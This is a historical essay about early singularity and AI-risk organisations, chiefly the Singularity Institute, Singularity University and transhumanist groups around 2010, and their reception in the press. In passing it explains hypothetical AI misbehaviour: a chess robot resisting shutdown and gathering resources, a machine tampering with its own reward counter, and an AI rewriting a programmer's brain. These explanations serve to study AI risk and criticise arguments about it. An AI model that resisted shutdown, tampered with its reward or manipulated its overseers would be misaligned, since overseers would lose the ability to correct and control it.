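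Burden and colleagues doubt that general intelligence requires consistent preferences, since people are generally intelligent and often behave inconsistently. A more important limit here is that the theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but does not restrict what they are. A machine that cared above all about obeying its owners could satisfy it. The drive for resources comes from goals that more resources always help achieve and that leave out everything else people care about. Many simple goals are like that, which makes the chess robot a serious warning but does not make the outcome inevitable. Omohundro did not claim that it was, and he ended his talk by hoping that designers could include human values.

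Even so, the shutdown argument angered some listeners. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to shout at him, although his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily.

### Why human values are hard to specify

Even the chess goal is easy to get wrong. The robot needs an internal counter of the games it has won. If its programmers tell it to make that counter as large as possible, it can stop playing and raise the number directly. Omohundro compared this to rats that press a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and ignore food. He proposed defining the goal by what should happen in the world, which is easier for chess than for human welfare.

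Yudkowsky loosely divided failures into technical ones, where the AI does not work as its programmers think it does, and philosophical ones, where it works as they intended but they intended the wrong thing. As an example of philosophical failure, he and his colleagues suggested in 2010 that an AI that faithfully held the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. People regard the change in moral views since then as progress and expect more of it, so the programmers would have to allow for changes they cannot foresee, even though most random changes would make things worse.

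The other difficulty is that people cannot list what they value. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that human values are extremely complicated and that introspection does not reveal how complicated. They suggested that an AI might have to learn them by watching people, asking questions or scanning brains, instead of being given a fixed list.

Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence might know what its makers meant and still have no reason to care. This was his answer to the common objection that it would surely know what they meant. The code is the AI itself, not a set of instructions for it to read and question. He thought programmers might manage to write code that did care, but they would have to design it deliberately, and a bad design could be disastrous. If they defined "doing what we mean" as making the programmer satisfied with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite the programmer's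 brain. He raised a related objection to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in which people's agreement would teach an AI to recognise happiness and happiness would then reinforce its actions. Yudkowsky objected that nothing in the proposal would make the AI do what people meant and not just what they said.

#### Keeping good goals

If the programmers succeed in building a Friendly AI, it will then rewrite itself, perhaps a million times. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected it to preserve its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Omohundro's robot resists learning checkers for the same reason. The institute was relying on this tendency to keep a Friendly AI friendly, but it would also preserve the goals of a badly designed AI.

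An AI could still damage its goals by accident. If it made a million changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Yudkowsky therefore looked to mathematical proof. Engineers had already used computer-checked proofs to verify a chip with 155 million transistors, which could not be repaired after sale. He hoped an AI could check its own changes in a similar way.

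That would be a large extension of the method, because engineers who verify a chip know exactly what it should compute, whereas nobody could state exactly what an AI should value. The 2010 paper therefore limited its promise to guaranteeing what the AI was trying to achieve, not the results in the world. Similarly, someone who inspected the chess computer Deep Blue could learn that it was looking for winning positions, but not that it would win.

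The institute's examples show that some natural ways of stating a goal fail, but not whether a better one would work, so the difficulty of the whole problem remained a matter of judgement. Yudkowsky criticised people who declared Friendly AI impossible, because a single success would refute them. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but nobody would solve it in time.

### A chain reaction with no second attempt

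The argument for urgency rested on Good's intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky explained by comparison with the first nuclear reactor. Whether a reactor sustains itself depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly withdrew a control rod until *k* reached 1.0006 and the reaction began to sustain itself.

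The reaction in the pile doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to control. This was because a few neutrons emerge about ten seconds late, which raises the average time between generations to roughly a tenth of a second. Without them, the same *k* (the average number of fissions each fission triggers) would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The physicists had built the pile up layer by layer, with no sudden change. Yudkowsky thought AI might cross a similar threshold, where the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers rises from 0.9994 to 1.0006. Years of slow research would then be no guide to how fast AI improved afterwards.

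The analogy shows how steady effort can lead to a sharp jump, but not that AI has such a threshold. Fermi could measure neutrons, and he calculated in advance which layer would make the pile critical. Nobody had measured an equivalent number for AI, and that number might not stay constant. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted in 2010 that an AI might run into diminishing returns once it had made the easiest improvements. They still expected rapid progress, partly because human-level software might arrive when there were already more than enough computers to run it, and partly because humans, as the first species able to build a technological civilisation, may be the least intelligent that could build one.

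As in 2001, Yudkowsky assumed a fast takeoff partly out of caution. This is a sensible planning rule, since a method that works in a fast takeoff will often work in a slow one. However, later readers often confused the rule with a forecast.

He concluded that researchers must solve the Friendly AI problem before anyone builds AGI. He still thought outside controls would fail against a smarter machine, so the one essential protection was an AI that did not want to hurt anyone.

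He had also softened his opposition to regulation since 2000. He doubted that controls on supercomputers would work, because laptops would soon be as powerful, but he said he would make no significant effort to fight them, since he did not expect the "good guys" to need such machines. The 2010 paper also argued that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give competitors. But it recommended research on international cooperation, to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety might win.

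### Summits, fellows and Less Wrong

The institute had few people to work on this. Its best-known activity was the Singularity Summit. Timelines lists one every year, in the Bay Area until 2008, then in New York in 2009, San Francisco in 2010 and New York again in 2011. In a series of blog posts that includes *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* and now carries the institute's later name, the institute reported that the 2010 Summit had over 600 attendees and 22 speakers. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), updated that August, gives the usual attendance as about 1,000, which looks high beside the 2010 figure.

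The institute began its Visiting Fellows programme in 2009, bringing in researchers from undergraduates to PhDs for two or three months to work on the foundations of AI and related topics. What it called its resident faculty grew from three people to as many as four in 2010, and its staff and representatives gave over a dozen presentations at half a dozen conferences that year. Michael Vassar, who became president in early 2009 after helping to run a music-licensing company, wanted more published research and better forecasts. Under his presidency the institute released *The Uncertain Future*, a website where people could enter their own estimates about coming technologies and see what those estimates implied.

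For a while the institute also paid people to try to build AGI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel became its director of research in 2007, and in 2008 the institute gave a grant to found his project OpenCog, which took on 11 interns that summer. Yudkowsky's chapter, which warned about researchers who assemble working parts without a deep understanding of the whole, came out the same year. The institute later gave OpenCog less emphasis, and Goertzel, who would publicly dispute its argument, stepped down as research director in 2010. Burden and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when the institute turned from creating advanced AI to making it safe, but the OpenCog grant is a good reason not to date the change too early.

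Less Wrong, a website about reasoning well, reached far more people than the Summits. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009 with essays he had written for Overcoming Bias, a blog founded by the economist Robin Hanson in 2006. By August 2011, Less Wrong had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than 25 places. The visitor count measures interest in rationality, and many of those readers may have had no opinion about AI.

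#### Money

Matched appeals, in which one or more donors promised a sum if the public gave as much, paid for much of the growth. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06. In early 2010 five sponsors matched another $100,000, bringing in $200,000 for the year's work, and donors could choose which proposed project to support. A third appeal ended in January 2011 and raised $250,000, half of it from Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Ten years before the 2010 appeal, Yudkowsky had thought that having a chance of developing AI before nanotechnology would take at least $100 million, 500 times what that appeal raised.

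In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that someone had been stealing from the institute. Timelines puts the loss reported for that year at $118,803, more than the public gave to the early 2010 appeal. In the 2011 plan the institute promised audited accounts, a conflict-of-interest policy and five independent board members. It also wanted credit lines to cover recurring cash shortages when it had to pay staff or rent halls. It said it would hire two more full-time researchers and run a summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and programmers if annual fundraising grew by $500,000.

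### A warning at a futurist conference

The Summit and the research gave the public different impressions. In the plan, the institute called the Summit a "TED-style" event about the opportunities and risks of advanced technology. Its speakers included Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. Somebody could attend for two days without learning that the organisers thought the singularity might kill everyone. When Singularity University bought the Summit in 2012, an observer, Joshua Fox, remarked that it had always been more like that university's work than the institute's.

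The word "singularity" caused the same trouble. The institute invited donors to buy "greater odds of a positive Singularity and lesser odds of human extinction", and in 2011 its first research priority was still "creating a positive singularity". This fitted its argument that a good outcome was possible but would take effort. However, anyone who had first come across the word in Kurzweil's books would probably have read the phrase as a promise. Yudkowsky and colleagues had opened their 2010 paper with a section called "What We're (Not) About", where they said their job was not to predict how things would go.

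The broad approach had benefits. By 2011 the Summit was starting to make a profit, and the institute credited it with attracting people who then did relevant work, including Omohundro and the philosopher David Chalmers. Omohundro is the clearest case. He spoke on self-improving AI at the 2007 Summit and published his paper on AI drives the following year. But he had chosen the subject before he spoke there, so the Summit may have spread his ideas more than it prompted them.

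#### Recruiting thinkers and givers

Yudkowsky's interest in rationality came out of the argument about AI. He also wrote a chapter on cognitive biases, or predictable errors of judgement, for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, and urged people to read it before his chapter on AI. He reasoned that few people would knowingly press a button that destroyed the world, so the danger lay in people who were confidently wrong about what the button did. He had also seen rationality as a way to recruit since at least 2003, when he hoped a book on it would attract very bright programmers.

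The institute called Less Wrong a key venue for recruitment and said that many visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. In February 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial in which Harry thinks like a scientist. According to Timelines, several of the larger donors first came across the institute through the serial. The 2011 plan added visits to mathematics and programming contests. The institute had already run two rationality training camps that year, and it wanted a separate organisation to take over the teaching so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI.

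The institute made a different appeal to people who wanted their giving to do as much good as possible, an approach then known as "optimal philanthropy". These donors did not need to be enthusiastic about futuristic technology, as long as they accepted that the stakes were enormous, that few people were working on the problem and that a modest gift might slightly improve the odds. The institute told them that it offered "unusually good philanthropic returns". The argument is weakest on the last point, because a tiny improvement in the odds of human survival is worth a great deal only if the gift produces it. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, examined that claim and was not persuaded.

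The institute recruited through Less Wrong and philanthropy, which brought it supporters who cared about arguments and would accept a strange conclusion if they found the argument for it convincing. But many of them had learned how to reason from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument they were judging, so their agreement was less independent than it might look.

In a 2011 plan, the institute also told supporters that it was "currently the only organization dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence". The claim depends heavily on taking "dedicated" to mean working only on AI risk, because the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, studied the dangers of advanced AI alongside other threats to humanity's future. The Singularity Institute knew this, and a few pages later in the plan it proposed running workshops with the Oxford institute.

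## Singularity University, 2008 to 2011: accelerating technology as a way to solve world problems

Singularity University had better-known backers than the Singularity Institute and a much more optimistic message. It was a summer school on NASA land in Mountain View, California, where graduates and executives paid to learn about fast-improving technologies and plan how to use them against poverty, hunger and climate change. The name came from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, although Peter Diamandis, who founded the school with him, told a reporter in its first year that he wasn't predicting a singularity.

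### From a book to a NASA campus

Diamandis had already started a similar school, the International Space University, with his friends Bob Richards and Todd Hawley in 1987. It teaches subjects from space engineering to space law. Years later Diamandis read Kurzweil's book and passed it to Richards. "I drank the Kool-Aid," Richards told Josh Dean, who visited the new university for Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009). Diamandis and Richards considered adding Kurzweil's ideas to the space course, then decided there was enough material for a separate university. Diamandis took the plan to Kurzweil in late 2007.

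About 50 people from the Bay Area attended Singularity University's founding conference at NASA's Ames Research Center on 20 September 2008. Salim Ismail, a former Yahoo manager who became the university's executive director, quoted one attendee, Google co-founder Larry Page, in his slides for *SU General Briefing* (2012). Page said that "99.99999%" of people were not working on something that could change the world, and that they needed training in how to do it.

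Kurzweil and Diamandis announced the university in February 2009 at the TED conference in Long Beach. In their press release, which SpaceRef published as *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), they named Google as the first corporate founder. Google gave $250,000, and some of its earliest employees each gave $100,000 of their own money. By September the school had raised more than $2 million, according to the Taipei Times (2009).

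NASA's part was smaller than it first looked. On 3 February NASA (2009) announced that it would lease the university space in its research park, and its press office described Pete Worden, the director of Ames, as one of the founders. NASA later clarified that Worden had hosted the founding conference, and that he and other staff had contributed ideas on its behalf, but that no NASA employee helped to run the university or had a financial interest in it. Staff could still lecture there or enrol as students. Nobody at NASA would speak on the record for *Saviours of mankind?*, a Financial Times feature that the Irish Times also ran. The university's NASA address is therefore evidence that it had a lease and the support of one centre director, but not that the agency endorsed Kurzweil's ideas.

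### Helping a billion people in ten years

Ismail's staff picked 40 students from more than 1,200 applicants for the first summer. They came from 13 countries and their average age was 31. The nine-week course cost $25,000, though about two dozen students had scholarships. For the first three weeks, experts lectured on ten fields, including AI, nanotechnology, medicine, energy and law. Students then studied one field more closely for three weeks, and spent the last three on team projects. More than 100 teachers and speakers worked for free, including Peter Thiel, who also donated to the Singularity Institute. There were no exams or papers. The school awarded no degrees or credits (Nature Asia-Pacific, 2010).

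Each team had to find a way to improve the lives of a billion people within ten years, starting from existing technology. The target is more plausible if growth is exponential, because a service that starts with 1,000 users and doubles every six months passes a billion in ten years. Software can occasionally spread like that, since an extra copy costs almost nothing. One team, Xidar, designed smartphone tools for responding to disasters, and another, One Global Voice, planned a platform for building text-message services in poorer countries. A third, Gettaround, let people rent out their idle cars through a phone app.

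The fourth team, Acasa, took on a harder problem, housing. It wanted to build concrete houses with a portable printer that would finish a one-storey house in two days. At that rate, a printer running nonstop would finish about 180 houses a year. If a billion people need 200 million homes, Acasa would need around 110,000 printers running for the full ten years. The method couldn't yet make roofs or foundations, and somebody at the final presentation asked whether shantytowns had the water pipes and sewers for so much new housing.

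Ismail counted four startups from the 2009 projects, ten from 2010 and eleven from 2011. Gettaround (later Getaround), a car-sharing company, won a TechCrunch startup competition in 2011. That is a good record for a summer course, but the number of companies is weak evidence of how many lives they improved. The Taipei Times reporter couldn't see how car-sharing would transform the lives of billions.

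In 2010 the course grew to ten weeks and 80 students from 35 countries, chosen from 1,600 applicants, according to Entrepreneur's *On this Curriculum*. Student teams worked on growing food in cities, home energy, clean water, reusing waste and living in space. That spring, about 40 people attended a nine-day course for executives at $15,000 each. If they all paid in full, the executive course took in about $600,000, three times what the Singularity Institute's appeal had raised early that year.

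### "Whether people like them or not"

The university's main argument, which Kurzweil made in the launch release, was that only accelerating technologies could grow large enough to deal with energy, the environment, disease and poverty. He projected that the power a dollar buys would keep doubling, so something that only the rich can afford today may be cheap enough for everyone in a decade or two. Diamandis went further. He told the Financial Times that food is an arrangement of atoms that the body can absorb, so tiny robots that rearranged atoms could make apples out of dust and end hunger.

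The argument works best where information is most of the cost, as in mapping a genome or running a phone service. It works less well for pipes, land and concrete, whose prices don't halve every year or two. Diamandis could extend it to food only by assuming robots that nobody had built. People also go hungry for reasons other than the cost of producing food. Some live in war zones, where cheap food would still have to reach them.

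Ismail added a second argument in a blog post, *The New York Times explained* (Ismail, 2010). He thought these technologies were probably coming "whether people like them or not", so somebody ought to study their consequences, good and bad. He argued that even a sceptic who thought the most dramatic changes unlikely should want a place to study them, because the effects would be so large.

Yudkowsky had started from the same two premises, but he wanted a few researchers to make AI safe before anyone built AGI, whereas Ismail wanted many leaders to learn to use the new tools. The difference comes from what each expected to happen by default. Training more responsible users helps if powerful technology is mostly useful and occasionally misused. But if a superintelligent machine would be dangerous whoever built it, training users doesn't reduce the danger and may lead more people to try to build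 one. Ismail assumed the first view in his post without arguing for it.

The environmentalist Bill McKibben said in the Financial Times feature that being able to do something gives people no insight into whether they should, and he wanted real debate before anybody crossed a line. Ismail told the same reporter that intelligent machines were going to happen and that "we need to be a step ahead", but he didn't say what that would involve.

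### How much students heard about dangerous AI

Ismail wrote in 2010 that the curriculum spent "significant time" on the risks of accelerating technologies. The course outlines support this claim for risk in general, but much less for AI risk.

An Indonesian blog copied the university's descriptions of its 2009 tracks, or fields of study, in two posts. The last of the five topics in the AI and robotics track, described in *High Advance Technology II* (2012), was "future directions", which covered technology trends, AI ethics, "runaway AI", "friendly vs. unfriendly AI" and when computers will match the brain. The policy, law and ethics track, described in *High Advance Technology* (2012), included "preventing risks from unfriendly AI, nanotech, and genetics", alongside patents, cybercrime, police states and the legal status of robots. Its teachers also planned to ask what the world would lose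 by not developing these technologies. The energy track covered events that could cause human extinction, such as asteroids, biological warfare, gamma-ray bursts and nuclear war.

So the organisers knew the Singularity Institute's argument, used its vocabulary and knew some of its people. Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research, advised the AI track. Neil Jacobstein, who co-chaired that track, appears with Goertzel and Kurzweil on a list of members published by the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks.

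Students probably spent few hours on unfriendly AI, though. The 2009 plan was for eight hours of classes a day, six days a week, or 144 hours over the three weeks of general lectures. If that time was divided evenly, each of the ten fields got about 14 hours and each of the five AI topics a little under three. Unfriendly AI shared its topic with half a dozen other subjects, so an hour seems a reasonable guess, with perhaps another hour in the policy lectures. The actual teaching may have differed from the plan, and a student who chose the AI or policy track for the middle three weeks may have heard much more. In 2010, by Ismail's own description, the second half of the programme went entirely to team projects, so lectures on any kind of risk had to fit into the first five weeks.

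Executives may have heard even less about the dangers. Ismail's 2012 slides list six technologies for the executive course and leave out the policy, law and ethics track, which the graduates still had. His "key takeaways" include "Abundance" and "Look forward not back". An AI lecturer could have discussed the dangers in a workshop, but the slides don't list this as part of the course.

Ismail's examples suggest what he meant by risk. His 2010 post mentioned the Gulf oil spill and the financial crisis, but not AI. A course that examined these serious failures of technology and management could honestly claim to take risk seriously, but its students might still leave without hearing why a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off.

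### The New York Times and the reply

In June 2010 the New York Times ran *Merely Human?* (2010), a long feature by the technology reporter Ashlee Vance, on the front of its Sunday business section. The article opens at the university during the nine-day course, with Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, talking to the class through a screen on a wheeled robot. Vance described the singularity as a time, perhaps only a couple of decades away, when "a superior intelligence will dominate" and life will change in ways people cannot predict. He then described humans and machines merging so smoothly that illness, ageing and death disappear.

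The first description is close to Vinge's and the second is Kurzweil's. Getting from the first to the second requires some reason to think that a dominant superior intelligence would want to merge with us or cure our diseases, and the Singularity Institute had spent most of the decade on that question. Vance called the school the "more concrete" side of the singularity and the hope of living for ever its "quasi-religious" side. The strongest example of the quasi-religious side was Kurzweil's statement that he intended to bring back the dead, including his own father.

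Ismail replied for the university in a post. He accepted that the feature was accurate but thought its narrow focus led readers away from the school's purpose of applying technology to global problems. He described the coming summer's work on energy, water, food and waste, and mentioned applicants from 85 countries. The correction was fair, since someone who read only the opening of Vance's article might have thought the students spent ten weeks preparing for immortality. But Ismail didn't dispute Vance's account of the singularity or offer an alternative, and his post uses the word only in the university's name.

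A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, found the feature "pretty credulous and uninformative", but reported that people at a transhumanist conference at Harvard kept mentioning it with excitement because it was in the Times. Supporters of the Singularity Institute were less happy. One searched the text for the institute's name and for Yudkowsky's and found neither. Another wondered whether the institute should stop using the word "singularity", since the public now associated it with utopian stories, and somebody pointed out that the institute would then have to change its name.

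### Horgan: a cult with a sales department

In *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American blog post, the science journalist John Horgan called the Times feature an "enormous puff piece" about a "cult". He objected that it treated the singularity as credible because clever, successful people believed in it. He wrote that he also knew clever, successful Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more likely. This is a good objection to an article that featured Google's founders so prominently.

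Kurzweil had argued that the brain must be at least 100 million times simpler than it appears, because its design is in the genome, and the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan's scientific objection was that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding new layers of complexity. The first draft of the human genome had produced few treatments after ten years, and attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease had mostly failed.

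Horgan was right that a short set of instructions can be very hard to follow. The genome builds a brain through chemistry, growth and years of experience, so a scientist could have all 50 million bytes and still be unable to work out the result. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who expected working models of the brain to lead to human-level AI, but it matters much less for Good's argument, which needs only a machine that can design better machines, whether or not it resembles a brain. The failure of Alzheimer's drugs shows that brains are hard to repair, which is a separate question from whether engineers can build something intelligent in another way.

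Horgan also suggested that Kurzweil might no longer believe his own forecasts and might be repeating them to sell books, lectures, food supplements and university courses. His only evidence of insincerity was the forecasts themselves and the list of products. He had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, which he called "a revival meeting for the faithful". Horgan didn't mention that the Singularity Institute ran the Summit, so a reader would naturally assume it was Kurzweil's.

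### Geraci: an old apocalypse in a new form

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religious studies at Manhattan College, made the comparison with religion in much more detail. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), published that December in *Zygon*, a journal about religion and science, compares popular books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat evil, replace the corrupt world with a perfect kingdom and give the faithful glorious new bodies. In the modern books, evolution will soon overcome the limits of the body, minds will move into machines and live for ever, and computers may recreate the dead. Both groups of writers say the change is certain.

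Geraci then looked for signs that these beliefs had spread. He found them in novels, a special report in an engineering magazine and a 2007 report by a committee of the US Congress. He also surveyed robotics hobbyists, mostly through websites such as robots.net, and 30% of respondents had read at least one of the books. Singularity University was his most recent example and "in many ways most dramatic". It was based at NASA, had funding from Google, drew over a thousand applicants and received a great deal of publicity.

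The parallel between the texts is convincing. Kurzweil himself called the work a "spiritual quest" and plans to resurrect his father, so it is reasonable for a scholar of religion to study him. Geraci's argument is weaker when he extends it from the books to the university. He relied on the school's web pages and press reports, which can show what the founders said and how much attention they attracted, but not what the students and donors believed.

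Some of that press coverage, however, suggests that the singularity was not the main interest of many people there. Dean expected science-fiction enthusiasts but met people "more interested in starting businesses". Ismail told him that he hadn't read any of Kurzweil's books. Dean concluded that the link with Kurzweil was mainly a marketing tool. Many students told Nature's reporter that they weren't singularitarians, and a participant wrote to The New Atlantis that most people there were not transhumanists. Google's spokesman, Chris DiBona, talked about bringing medicine to remote places and said that some of the rest felt like science fiction to him.

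Kurzweil did influence the school, however. Diamandis said that the idea for it came from Kurzweil's book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009). In the opening week the founders screened a film about Kurzweil, *Transcendent Man*, as Diamandis wrote in HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009). Dean watched a lecturer predict that people might be able to back up their minds before 2018, while the students calmly went on typing. Most likely, Kurzweil's ideas attracted money and talent and made some strange forecasts seem ordinary on campus, without requiring most people there to believe in digital resurrection. The hobbyist survey doesn't settle the matter, because robotics fans on specialist websites aren't typical of the public, and people often read books they disagree with.

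The comparison is not enough to dismiss the singularity, because resemblance to a religious story does not show whether a forecast is true. A warning that a river will flood a town resembles the story of Noah, but somebody still has to measure the river to find out whether the warning is right. Geraci knew this and left open whether the predictions were plausible. Horgan came closer to the mistake by using the word "cult", though he also gave separate scientific reasons.

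The resemblance still matters because most people would like to live for ever and see their dead parents again. Anyone who finds a forecast of exactly that should ask whether the evidence would persuade someone who didn't want it to be true. This suspicion applies less to the Singularity Institute, which expected a superintelligence to kill everyone unless researchers did something very difficult first. Few people find that prospect comforting, although it might be flattering to belong to the small group trying to prevent it.

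### Who was missing from the story

Diamandis told the Financial Times that the university had no connection with other groups, books or events that used the word "singularity". He used the word as a "catch-all phrase" for exponentially growing technologies with large effects. Using a famous word this way was convenient for the university, but it made it harder to explain what the Singularity Institute did. Few of the journalists and scholars who covered the university helped to clear up the confusion.

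| Coverage | Treatment of Singularity University | Treatment of the Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| *Saviours of mankind?*, 2009 | Main subject | One mention, as host of an annual summit on the future |
| Popular Science, 2009 | Main subject | No mention |
| Vance, June 2010 | Main example of the movement | No mention |
| Horgan, 2010 | One of Kurzweil's ventures | No mention by name, though he attacked its Summit |
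| Geraci, December 2010 | Most dramatic example of the belief | No mention, though Goertzel appears as an associate of the university |
| Time, February 2011 | One of Kurzweil's projects | Named separately, with a brief mention of friendly AI |

Journalists could have found the other side of the story. *The Singularity Goes Mainstream*, Reason's short item about Vance's feature, pointed readers to the magazine's column on the 2009 Summit, "Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?"

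Time did better in February 2011, when it put the singularity on its cover. In the cover article, Lev Grossman named both organisations, explained that the institute wanted AI to be friendly as well as powerful, and acknowledged that a superior form of life might be bad for the people who created it. But he focused mainly on Kurzweil, and the editors' headline was "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

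## Transhumanist and technology-policy groups around 2010

Four smaller groups also discussed the singularity around 2010, though none existed mainly to bring one about or make it safe. Humanity+ was a membership organisation for transhumanists. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) was a think tank, the Foresight Institute promoted nanotechnology, and the Lifeboat Foundation collected plans for surviving global disasters. They shared board members, advisers and speakers with the Singularity Institute and Singularity University, but as organisations they committed themselves to much less. Their official positions were roughly as follows, although their leaders often held firmer views.

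| Group | What is the singularity? | How likely, and when? | Will it go well by default? | Hasten, steer or delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity+ | A conjecture on which transhumanists disagree | No official view | New technology could lead to wonderful or terrible outcomes | Speed up good uses of technology and reduce the risks |
| IEET | No official definition | No official view | New technology needs good policy to turn out well | Steer technology through regulation and fair access |
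| Foresight Institute | No official definition | No official view | Nanotechnology should bring great benefits if designers take care | Hasten nanotechnology, with safeguards |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Something humanity is moving towards, with no definition | It is coming, but no date | People need defences in order to survive | Build defences quickly and sometimes withhold dangerous knowledge |

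### Humanity+

The World Transhumanist Association, which had about 5,000 members in 2007, renamed itself Humanity+. Its closest thing to a creed was *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Twenty-two people wrote the first version, including Bostrom, Pearce and Max More. Others revised it over the years, and the Humanity+ board adopted a version with eight short clauses in March 2009.

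The text does not use the word "singularity". The board recognised serious risks, "especially from the misuse of new technologies", including realistic scenarios in which people lose most or all of what they value. It wanted governments and donors to heavily fund efforts to reduce existential risks, improve health and human foresight, and relieve suffering. It mentioned AI only in the seventh clause, where it supported the well-being of all sentient beings, including "any future artificial intellects".

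Misuse usually means that a person does harm with a tool. Omohundro's chess robot does harm although nobody misuses it, so the declaration's main example of risk leaves out the one that most worried the Singularity Institute. The declaration says that technology might destroy everything valuable and that people might owe something to intelligent machines, but not that such a machine might cause the destruction. A person can worry both about the harm machines might do and about how they are treated, but these concerns can conflict, because switching off a dangerous machine is a harder decision if the machine can suffer.

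The board had good reason to be vague, because transhumanists disagreed about the singularity. James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist at Trinity College in Connecticut, had been the association's executive director. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), he reported that most Singularitarians expected a singularity by 2050 but that only a minority of transhumanists did. He thought the association's leaders had won academic respectability by leaving the more dramatic forecasts to others, and that the Singularitarians had then gained an advantage over them.

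Humanity+ reached the public mainly through its conferences and *h+ Magazine*, which began in 2008. The magazine's first editor, R. U. Sirius, had edited the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000* and covered life extension, brain implants and robots as well as AI. The summit at Harvard in June 2010 took place on the weekend that the New York Times ran Vance's feature. Its theme was the rise of the "citizen scientist", someone who does research outside a university or company. Kurzweil and Wolfram both spoke. The programme was for people excited about technology, and someone could follow it closely without learning why anyone thought superintelligence was dangerous by default.

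#### The fight over the board

The Humanity+ board included Vassar, who was president of the Singularity Institute, and Goertzel, who publicly disputed the institute's central argument in late 2010. It also included Sonia Arrison, whom The New Atlantis identified as a founder of Singularity University. A statement on AI risk that all three could sign would probably have been about as general as the declaration.

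Hughes wrote that in 2009 libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned to take over the board, pushing out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, who wanted to build self-governing cities at sea. In his view, Peter Thiel's money then helped them dominate the movement. In Hughes's surveys of members in 2003, 2005 and 2007, left-wing transhumanists had outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one.

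Hughes belonged to the side that lost, and he gave no vote counts and traced no payments from Thiel to the campaign, though an organised minority can win an election if few members vote. The new board was in place by late January 2009, two months before it adopted the declaration, which calls for solidarity with people all over the world and contains nothing about a singularity. The board may have kept older wording, but if Singularitarians had taken control, they did not use it to change the organisation's official beliefs.

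### The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

Bostrom and Hughes founded IEET in 2004 to support a different kind of transhumanist politics. It published a blog and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and in 2006 it started a programme on threats to the future of civilisation. In its profile on Idealist, a directory of nonprofit organisations, IEET says it aims to shape policies that spread the benefits and reduce the risks of technology in general, without singling out AI.

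Hughes called his position technoprogressive. The Extropians had blamed government regulation for slow progress in science and medicine, and they expected technology to make the state irrelevant. Hughes wanted governments to pay for research, test new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, if necessary through universal health care. If a treatment doubled people's memory, for example, selling it only to those who could afford it would turn a difference in wealth into a difference in ability. In 2007, 16% of those who answered his survey called themselves technoprogressive.

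#### Regulation instead of a ban

Hughes (2007) applied the same politics to disasters in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, a reply to Bill Joy. He agreed with Joy that engineered diseases, self-copying nanomachines and hostile AI might be catastrophic, though he called hostile AI the most speculative. He thought even a slight chance of a disaster that large deserved dramatic action.

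He did not think the action should be a ban. He answered Joy's precedent, the American decision to give up biological weapons, by pointing out that the Soviet Union and several other countries had signed the treaty against such weapons and then secretly expanded their programmes. He added that researchers need to study dangerous germs to make vaccines, and that giving up new technology would leave people more exposed to natural dangers such as new diseases and asteroids. Renunciation might therefore be the riskier choice over several decades.

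Hughes also rejected relying on scientists, companies or individual governments to regulate themselves. He proposed international agencies that could inspect laboratories and enforce rules through economic sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. Governments would pay for research into defences and safe design, partly through a tax on firms that profited from the risky technologies. He thought private investors would never fund this research because there is little profit in preventing a hypothetical apocalypse.

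AI was the hardest case. Inspectors can visit a nuclear reactor, but Hughes thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI research, so any surveillance would have to cover the whole information network. He suggested that the groups that fight computer viruses could also look out for "self-willed" machines. He wrote that if minds emerge from complex information processing, one might already appear spontaneously, because the technology connected through the internet was as complex as a human brain.

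The Singularity Institute worried about programs that people would build and improve on purpose. That danger is much more plausible than a mind emerging from a large amount of connected hardware, which is no more likely than one emerging from a network of water pipes. Hughes was also mistaken about facilities, at least for the most capable systems. Companies now train these in enormous data centres that inspectors could find, although anyone who has the finished files can run copies elsewhere.

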